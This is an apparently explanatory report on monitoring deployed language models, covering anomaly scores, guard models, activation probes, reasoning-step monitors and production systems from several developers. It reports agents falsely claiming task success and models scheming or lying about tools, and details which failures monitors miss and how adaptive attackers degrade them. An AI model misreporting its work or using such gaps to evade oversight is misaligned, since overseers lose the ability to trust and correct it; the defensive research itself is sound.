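A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every fragment a probability of 0.5. A string of random characters, which some automated jailbreaks add to a request, has a much higher perplexity. But because perplexity is an average, a short oddity may barely raise the perplexity of a long text. If 99 fragments have a probability of 0.5 and one has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 2.13.

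Mahalanobis distance measures how far a model's activations lie from their usual range. Let h be the list of activations for a conversation and μ the average list for normal conversations. The matrix C records how much each number normally varies and which numbers vary together:

D = √( (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Suppose each conversation is described by only two numbers, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. A conversation at (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5. One at (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7 because the combination is unusual, even though neither number is unusual by itself.

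A guard model learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. This is a more direct indicator of safety than the anomaly scores, which measure only whether the conversation resembles earlier ones.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested all three scores in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They calculated perplexity with a model trained on safe conversations, and Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's activations. Neither calculation needs access to the model that wrote the answers, so an employer that rents its screening model could use both.

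### Setting a threshold from normal traffic

A detector raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores a sample of harmless traffic and picks the value that a chosen share of the sample exceeds. Low false positive rates require large samples, because otherwise the threshold depends on very few conversations. Feng and colleagues used 2,160 safe conversations and a false positive rate of 1%, which leaves about 22 conversations above the threshold. At 0.1%, only two would be above it, and the threshold would depend heavily on which two happened to be in the sample.

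A sample of real traffic may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the attacks hardly affect a threshold set at 1%, but they could badly distort one set at 0.01%.

Repeated checks produce extra false alarms, just as testing many attributes does in an audit. A drift test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). To limit these false alarms, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for monitoring a stream of decisions by a language model, simulates whole streams and sets its alarm levels so that at most 5% of the streams without a shift ever raise an alarm.

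### Why unusual is not the same as harmful

Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their monitors' training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share flagged to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to 10.9%.

They then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined "normal", and the false-alarm rate for Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6% with no loss of recall. This repair is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but the resulting rate is still more than seven times the 1% rate for familiar conversations. A monitor that blocks whatever it flags would therefore be biased against Swahili speakers.

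Harmful requests can also look perfectly normal, like the order for polite letters to use in a fraud.

The same applies to drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that detecting a shift does not establish its cause or consequences. For example, customers at the bank might have made the extra balance enquiries only because it was payday.

One alternative is to monitor the model's error rate directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered standard benchmark questions that became too hard for it partway through. The method estimated the error rate from a limited number of human-checked answers and many labels from another language model, and the extra labels triggered the alarm sooner. Such an alarm means that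 the answers are probably getting worse, which is more useful than knowing that the questions have changed. But the method requires questions with right answers and people to check some of the model's responses.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Harmful requests may be much rarer than the one in a thousand assumed in the earlier example. Suppose the general assistant receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 45%.

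| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Harmful requests missed | 55 | 55 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Review time at two minutes per flag | 335 hours | 35 hours |

The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes constant recall, but a stricter threshold also misses more harmful requests. The average recall of the guard model that Feng and colleagues tested fell from 38.8% at a false positive rate of 1% to 33.7% at 0.5%.

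Whether a precision of 0.4% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with flagged requests. If acting on a correct flag gains g and acting on a false one costs c, acting is worthwhile on average when precision exceeds c / (g + c). Suppose a review costs £2 and stopping a fraud saves £500. The net gain from a correct flag is £498, so the break-even precision is 2/500, or 0.4%, which even the left-hand column just reaches. If the operator instead blocks every flagged request automatically, and each wrongly blocked customer costs it £50 in lost business, the break-even precision rises to about 9%.

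*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculated break-even points for monitors that flag a doubtful step in a model's reasoning so that the model can reconsider it. The break-even points varied widely. In one case, more than 70% of the monitor's flags could be wrong and it would still improve overall accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, 56% to 59% of the flags had to be correct to break even, because false alarms often led the model to abandon correct reasoning.

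Some researchers now report precision at an assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict that another model was about to act unethically. It assumed that 8% of cases were unethical and required a monitor to miss no more than 25% of them and achieve at least 70% precision. No model met both conditions, although 8% is 800 times the rate in the table above.

### Recall on failures that a monitor has not seen

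A monitor is most valuable when it catches a failure that its developers did not foresee. Existing guard models are difficult to test for this because their developers trained them on huge collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a deliberately limited set of about 85,000 labelled conversations. They tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that were missing from this set, and used a language model to check that the set did not contain them.

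The models came from two families, Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 32 billion). To combine the scores, they added a weighted anomaly score to the guard's own:

combined score = guard score + λ · anomaly score

They tuned the weight λ without using the new failures, choosing the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives recall for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at a false positive rate of 1%.

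| Type of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
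| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The reported averages include the familiar conversations in the first row. For the seven new failures alone, the averages are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. The improvement is about the same size, but it starts from a lower average than the one reported.

Results also varied widely around the averages. The monitors found most jailbreaks but almost no insecure code or dishonesty about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity works well on flattery, where many words are unusual, but poorly on lies about tools, where only a few are. An operator worried about agents that misreport their actions would gain almost nothing from any of these monitors.

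Larger guard models generally did better, but a smaller guard with anomaly scores added sometimes matched a larger one. The smallest Qwen model with both scores had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guard 20 times its size. The benefit was less consistent for Gemma, where adding both scores to the largest model raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The benefit also nearly disappeared at stricter thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combined monitors based on the 9-billion-parameter model were only one or two points better than the guard alone.

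Two other remedies were less successful. Five guard models together did no better than one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Training a guard on six of the new failures helped it recognise the seventh in some cases, such as scheming. For most failures, however, this added little to what several guards, each trained on a single new failure, could already find collectively.

As in deployment, the monitors had no examples of the failures they had to find, but the test was artificial in other respects. Language models wrote many of the conversations, and a commercial guard has far broader training than these monitors had, so it might recognise more of the failures. The false positive rate is probably too low, because it was measured on safe conversations of the same kind as the training data. Real customers bring new languages and subjects every day, and the Swahili test illustrates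 what can happen then.

### A fingerprint of the model's layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) looks for anomalies in how a model's activations change from one layer to the next. The idea is that these changes are smooth for an ordinary request, while an attack forces an abrupt change of direction at some layer.

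1. The model reads the prompt. Before it writes anything, the monitor records the activations hₗ of every layer l at the last text fragment.
2. It subtracts each layer's activations from the next layer's: δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.
3. It compares these differences with their mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ in about 200 clean examples, and combines them into one score per layer: sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖.
4. It puts the scores of all the layers on a common scale and calculates the Mahalanobis distance between this profile and the clean ones.
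5. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the system returns a standard refusal.

The calculation adds less than 0.1% to the running time and needs no examples of attacks. It uses the deployed model's activations, so a customer who rents a model cannot use it.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 300 jailbreak prompts of three kinds. The monitor caught 92% to 100% of the best-known kind, in which the user tells the model to play an unrestricted character, and 62% to 100% of the others. To test prompt injection, they hid instructions in emails and in questions about code. The monitor caught every injection written as ordinary text. It was less reliable on malicious code hidden among other code, catching from 43% on Llama-3-8B to 100% on the largest model.

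They also trained backdoors into the models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. With the monitor running, the attacks succeeded on average 0.7% to 4.2% of the time, depending on the model. These averages leave out two backdoored models that misbehaved even without the trigger. Including them raises the figure for Llama-3-8B from 4.2% to 9.4%.

The method has a high false positive rate. Min and colleagues aimed for 10%, but with so few clean examples the actual rates were 12% to 22%. At those rates, an assistant that received a million harmless requests would refuse at least 120,000 of them. The clean examples must also come from the same kind of work as the live traffic, since a general set did not work for emails or code. A company whose model only answers emails could meet this requirement, but it is a serious obstacle for a general assistant.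 The injection test was especially favourable because its clean examples came from the same small benchmark as the attacks.

### Faulty steps in a model's reasoning

Other monitors check the model's stated reasoning. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; not the group that tested attribution scores on comments) describes one built from an ordinary language model and a detailed prompt. The monitor receives each reasoning step as the deployed model writes it, along with the question and all earlier steps. It stops the model if it finds a misreading, a logical fallacy, a miscalculation, a loop, a digression or an unsupported conclusion.

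Three doctoral students marked the first faulty step in 2,429 pieces of reasoning. Some of the faults were natural errors in logic, arithmetic and code problems, and four published attacks caused the rest. On a test set of 600, Gemini-3-Flash, used as the monitor, identified the first faulty step 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the best existing method. It was least accurate on logical fallacies, at 77%. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the monitor, overall accuracy was 90%.

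All 600 pieces of reasoning contained a fault, so Wang and colleagues measured false positives on separate, correct pieces. The monitor wrongly stopped 2.1% of those from one benchmark and 5.8% from another. In a live test on 200 school mathematics questions, the monitor reduced one attack's success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 89% to 0.5%. It also cut short runaway loops that would have used thousands of words.

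Most of these problems have a definite answer, which makes a wrong step easier to identify than in a model's assessment of a job applicant. A statement such as "Her experience is less relevant" may be debatable, but it is not a miscalculation. The monitor also has access only to what the model writes, so the ordinary-sounding reasons that concealed a bias in the hiring audits could pass all of these checks. It cannot be used with services that return only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

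### Agents that wrongly report success

A customer-service agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and tests whether a monitor can detect it from the conversation record.

The main data were 9,876 runs of a public benchmark, tau2-bench, in which agents deal with simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark checks the final state of the database to determine whether the agent completed the task. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent ended by claiming success. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often concluded in its reasoning, without checking, that an action must have worked.

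The detector counts words and pairs of words in the conversation and feeds the counts to a standard classifier, which takes about a thousandth of a second. Advani ranked the runs by score and calculated what reviewers would find if they read only the most suspicious ones.

| Share of runs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Half the flags are false at the 10% level, which is reasonable for a list that people will review but not for automatic action. Precision is much better than in the earlier example because the base rate is higher. The comparison included only false and genuine successes, and about 7% of those runs were false successes.

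Advani also reports that the best language-model judge found only 13% of false successes when flagging 10% of runs. This comparison seems unfair to the judge. Its published recall and precision imply that nearly half the runs in its test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge could find no more than about 22% of them by flagging 10% of the set. A fairer measure is the probability that a monitor scores a false success higher than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The detector reached about 0.83 on new tasks and the best judge 0.64, so the detector appears to be better, but not five times better.

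The detector depended heavily on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, this probability fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. A version of the detector given 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new business reached 0.79 to 0.83. A second test, which used only the sequence of actions in 1,879 runs by older coding agents, gave a probability of 0.95.

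Of the four studies, this one is closest to deployment. The models are fairly recent, the tasks are ordinary customer requests and the failures were not planted, although the customers were simulated. A company that can look up whether a refund exists should do that first, so a monitor that infers failures from wording is most useful where no such check is possible.

### What laboratory recall says about live use

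The next table shows the precision that each study's best or most typical result would give at two base rates, assuming that recall and the false positive rate stayed the same in live use. For Advani's detector, the false positive rate is calculated from the share of runs flagged and the precision.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1 case in 10 is real | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is real |
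|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 1% | 83% | 0.4% |
| Min and colleagues, text injections | 100% | 13% | 46% | 0.08% |
| Wang and colleagues, reasoning steps | 92% | 2.1% | 83% | 0.4% |
| Advani, false success | 72% | 5.4% | 60% | 0.1% |

The monitor with perfect recall has the lowest precision in both columns, so high recall is not very informative without the false positive rate.

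The relevant column depends on the failure. Mistakes in reasoning and false reports of success can be common, so monitors for them could be useful at roughly their laboratory performance. Deliberate attacks on a general assistant are likely to be much rarer, and none of the four monitors has a false positive rate low enough for people to review every flag for them, let alone for the system to block every flagged request.

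Recall is also likely to be higher in the laboratory than in deployment. Detectors do worse when attackers adapt to them, as Min and colleagues confirmed with their own method. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors have lower recall on the harmful requests a model would answer than on those it would refuse anyway, so overall recall overstates the protection they add.

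Poor laboratory results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a monitor finds fewer than 3% of lies about tools when researchers have collected over a thousand clear examples, an operator has no reason to expect it to find more in live use.

An operator can easily estimate a monitor's false positive rate on its own traffic without labelling any requests. When only one request in 10,000 is harmful, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of requests that the monitor flags during a silent trial week is a good estimate of that rate. Recall is harder to measure because the operator would have to find the attacks that the monitor missed.

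## Monitors measured on live traffic

Large providers screen live requests automatically, even though false alarms far outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. Typically, an activation probe or a small classifier checks all traffic, and a stronger model checks only what the first monitor flags. Published results mostly concern misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking.

### Two stages and what they cost

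The probe or small classifier scores each exchange, meaning a customer's request and as much of the answer as the model has written. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes out as usual. Otherwise the system sends the exchange to the stronger model, which helps decide whether to stop the answer. Because a false alarm by the probe triggers an extra check instead of blocking the customer, the operator can set the threshold low.

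As an invented example, suppose the general assistant answers a million requests a day at 1p each, or £10,000 a day. A strong classifier costs 0.2p per check and a probe costs 0.0001p.

| Design | Checks by the strong classifier | Daily cost of monitoring | Compared with the cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on everything | 1,000,000 | £2,000 | 20% |
| Probe on everything, strong classifier on 5% | 50,000 | £101 | 1% |

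If c₁ is the compute used by the probe, c₂ the compute used by the strong classifier and e the share of exchanges escalated, the average compute per request is c₁ + e · c₂. Here, the strong classifier accounts for almost all of it.

Errors combine in a similar way. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful requests and the classifier recognises 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The classifier can't catch the other 5% of harmful requests, because the probe doesn't escalate them. If the probe escalates 5% of harmless requests and the classifier refuses 1% of those, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 a day.

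### How a probe learns

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results:

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the list of activations at text fragment t, and σ converts the sum into a probability. To train the probe, developers run the model on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless and adjust w and b, but not the model itself, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

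The labels cause a difficulty because they describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every fragment as it appears. A harmful exchange may begin with a perfectly innocent sentence, and a probe that learned to treat such sentences as harmful would cause many false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the production system of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two remedies. During training, the probe's raw scores (the sums before conversion to a probability) are averages over 16 fragments, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. The training also gives each position a weight that depends on its averaged score zₜ:

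weightₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

For example, if a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −3, 2 and 3 at four positions, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.2%, 27% and 73%, so the innocent opening hardly affects what the probe learns. In a harmless exchange, the same formula gives the most weight to the highest-scoring position, where a false alarm is most likely.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 operations per fragment, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier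 2% of the size of the model being guarded.

However, a probe is tied to one model, so the developer has to train or at least test it again after an update.

### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a monitor scores real traffic but does not act on it. The operator records which requests the monitor would have refused and how many it would have escalated. This tests the monitor on the languages and subjects in customers' requests.

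Khatri's *Undercurrent* (2026), an open-source library for running probes, can connect a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the answer before the next fragment, but it may delay the answer. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue. It adds no delay but can only observe, which is enough for a shadow deployment. For an inline probe, the operator must also decide whether the system continues the answer ("fail-open") or stops it ("fail-closed") if the probe doesn't respond in time.

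A shadow deployment cannot show how people react to refusals. Some customers will reword a harmless question and attackers will change their approach, so the refusal rate may differ once the monitor starts blocking requests.

### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic's system looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

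z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, such a combination missed fewer attacks than a probe or classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed with each other less than two classifiers did. The combination differs in this respect from Feng and colleagues' group of five similar guard models.

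The shadow deployment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic compared this design with three others:

| System | Extra computation (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers | Testers' attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
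| Earlier system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on everything | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 means that the new system needs 3.5% of the extra computation the earlier system needed, not that it adds 3.5% to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic's original classifiers, described in 2025, added 23%. If the earlier system in the table added about as much, the new one adds less than 1%.

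Most of the compute saved over the pair of classifiers comes from the probe. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If a check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the pair takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. A probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges takes about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

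Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but the improvement is smaller against the earlier system in their own comparison, whose rate was 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Anthropic measured robustness separately by offering bounties to testers who looked for a single strategy that would make the model answer all eight weapons-related questions. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five questions, with each answer meeting at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. In an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system and no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

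This result is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the pair of classifiers, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also broke through that pair more thoroughly than the paid testers had, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

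### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to recognise because security engineers ask very similar questions for legitimate reasons. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed a prompt. They compared the probes with three Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts.

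| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Selected new probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
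| Older attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and includes test sets not shown here. By this measure, the selected probe did slightly worse than Flash and Pro but better than Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' cost. A variant of the probe had an error of 2.50%, which doesn't support a statement by Kramár and colleagues that it outperformed all the language models. But the margins of error are wide, so the probes may be about as good as Flash and Pro.

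The older probes failed on very long prompts because they were trained only on short ones. The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and a hundred suspicious fragments barely change an average over 900,000. Using the highest score instead creates 900,000 opportunities for a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten fragments and uses the highest average, which reduced the false alarm rate on long prompts to 1.2%. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

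Other unfamiliar inputs remained difficult. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks written by an automated tester, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

They also tested a two-stage system that relied on the probe's score when it was very low or very high and sent the remaining prompts to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error again overlap. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. The error rates come from test sets rather than live screening, but the harmless prompts include real user traffic.

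### A probe for hacking by agents

An agent may do hours of legitimate programming before a user asks it to break into something. A monitor that can find the harmful part of the conversation lets the operator stop only that part. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that finds the harmful part for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. Unlike a linear probe, this probe has a small memory that it updates with each fragment of the conversation, so each score can reflect what came earlier.

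Another language model divided about 52,000 training conversations into passages and labelled over a million of those passages. Alfano and colleagues then compared the probe with language models acting as monitors, including the open model Kimi K3, on 6,282 other conversations. They set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
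|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harmful passages flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding harmful passages, but it also flagged more harmless ones. The two were almost equally good at identifying which conversations an operator should investigate. The probe's advantage was larger at a stricter setting, which aimed to flag only 1% of harmless conversations. At that setting, the probe flagged 80% of the harmful conversations and Kimi K3 flagged 65%.

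The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from labels produced by the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. The evaluation also left out passages that the labelling model could not classify confidently, which are probably the hardest ones.

These were all recorded conversations, but just over half came from real deployments, and the probe did worse on those. At the 1% setting, it detected 73% of the harmful deployment conversations but 92% of the harmful synthetic ones. It also flagged harmless deployment conversations more often than harmless synthetic ones. In a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting, while three language models that assessed whole sessions flagged at most 0.09%.

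An alarm may also come too late to prevent harm. In 28% of the harmful test conversations, the probe's first alarm came after the first harmful passage, and in another 6% the probe raised no alarm.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the answer are counted as blocked, the share of all attempts that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so this result does not show how well the probe would withstand someone who could adapt to it.

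The speed measurements are useful because a probe that adds very few operations can still slow the model. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared one of the four processors, and the typical wait for the first words rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

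### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response. It monitors OpenAI's internal traffic, so it mainly covers what the company's own agents do, not misuse by customers.

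Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI design for monitoring customers' requests, in which a fast classifier first checks whether the subject is biology and a slower one then checks for harmful content. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, is meant to detect attacks from the start. OpenAI's design would presumably send many ordinary biology questions to the slower classifier.

The need for such safeguards has grown. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

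OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). This figure cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 3.5, which is relative to an older monitor. OpenAI gave the 20% figure when it paused some training of its most advanced models, so it may cover more than screening customers' requests.

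### Why there is a refusal rate but no recall figure

A provider can calculate its refusal rate by counting refusals, but recall also depends on how many harmful requests the monitor missed, which nobody has counted.

In a two-stage system, reviewers can find some of the missed requests by reading exchanges that the probe escalated and the classifier cleared. At Anthropic's rates, about 54,500 of every million exchanges would fall into this group. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of them and find two harmful ones, which gives an estimate of about 109 in the whole group. If 300 of the 500 refusals were correct, recall is at most 300 / (300 + 109), or 73%. With only two cases found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to about 390, so the upper limit on recall could be from 43% to 96%.

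This calculation leaves out harmful requests that the probe did not escalate. If there are 50 among the other 945,000 exchanges, reviewers would have to read about 57,000 exchanges for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Providers therefore measure detection in other ways. Anthropic's bounties show how much effort a successful attack takes. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic, which is easier to justify than reading customers' conversations.

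### Bias and drift need their own measurements

The live results on weapons and hacking don't show whether the monitor is biased. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% could hide a rate of 0.04% for most customers and 0.24% for the 5% who write in a particular language. In a million requests, the two groups would have 380 and 120 refusals respectively, enough to detect the difference in rates easily. A shadow deployment is a good time to compare them because the monitor has not yet blocked anyone.

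Bommasani and colleagues' study of real job applications used live data, but it measured the hiring algorithms' decisions, not how well a monitor detected unfair ones.

A provider can start checking for drift by tracking the refusal rate. If the system refuses 500 of a million requests in one week and 600 of a million in the next, the increase is about three standard errors (100 / √1,100), so it is unlikely to be chance. The cause might be a wave of attacks, a large new customer in an unusual field, or a model update after which the probe no longer fits. The refusal rate would not reveal every kind of drift. For example, a screening model could start to score applicants differently without receiving any requests about weapons.

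### What logging costs in privacy

A probe can run without storing conversations. Anthropic's probe needs to keep only a running average from one fragment to the next. But someone has to read the text to find out whether an alarm was justified, so the provider has to store it for at least a while.

Storing activations instead of text is impractical. The probe for Beam reads 5,120 numbers per fragment. At two bytes each, the numbers for a typical test conversation of 19,200 fragments would take up nearly 200 megabytes, compared with less than 100 kilobytes for its text. To test a new probe on last month's traffic, a provider would therefore need to have kept the text and to run the model on it again. A shadow deployment avoids this by scoring the traffic as it arrives. The provider can then keep only the scores, although it can't tell from them which alarms were right.

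Measuring recall intrudes most on privacy because it requires reading conversations that no monitor flagged, almost all of which are harmless. Developers also have a reason to train on real conversations. Alfano and colleagues' probe did worse on deployment data than on synthetic data, even though deployment data made up 53% of its training conversations.

Google DeepMind removed personal data from the user traffic that Kramár and colleagues used. This reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it, because a question about a rare illness or an unreleased product may identify the writer even without a name. Removing personal details also makes it harder to check whether a monitor treats groups of customers equally.

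A provider could instead keep flagged exchanges until someone has reviewed them and delete the rest quickly. At Anthropic's rates, it would keep 500 exchanges in a million if it kept only the refused ones, or 55,000 if it kept everything the probe escalated. A thief who broke into the logs would find much less, but nobody could later search the deleted exchanges for attacks the probe had missed.

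## How API authentication and authorization work, and what scans and decoy servers show

A thief who has copied a customer's API key may send only ordinary requests, such as text to translate or code to fix. A monitor that looks for requests about weapons or hacking would allow all of these, so stopping the thief depends on authentication and authorization.

### Static keys

The simplest credential is a static API key, normally a long random string. The provider usually stores only a hash of the key, a scrambled version that can't feasibly be turned back into the original. When a request arrives, the server hashes the key sent with it and looks for a match among the stored hashes.

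Guessing an API key is impractical because a string of 32 letters and digits has 62³² possible values, or about 2 × 10⁵⁷. Thieves instead copy keys from source code, web pages, configuration files and chat messages. Unless the provider adds other checks, a copied key works from anywhere until someone cancels it.

### Tokens that expire

OAuth 2, a widely used standard for giving software limited access, lets an organisation replace the permanent key with a temporary token. For the employer's recruiting software, it might work like this:

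1. The recruiter logs in at an authorization server, and the software proves its own identity there.
2. The server issues a token. It states who the token is for, which service may accept it (the audience), what the holder may do (the scope) and when it expires.
3. The server signs the token with a private key.
4. The software sends the token with each request to the model's gateway.
5. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, then the audience, scope and expiry time.

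A thief can read a signed token but can't extend its life, because changing even one character makes the signature invalid. (OAuth 2 also allows tokens that are just random strings, which the gateway has to look up.)

If a token lasts 15 minutes and theft is equally likely at any moment, a thief can use it for seven and a half minutes on average. But a thief who still has access to the machine can take the next token. Many programs also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived secret for obtaining new access tokens, and stealing that is much closer to stealing a static key. A gateway that checks only a token's signature and stated details will also keep accepting it for up to 15 minutes after the employer has closed the account.

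### Programs without stored secrets

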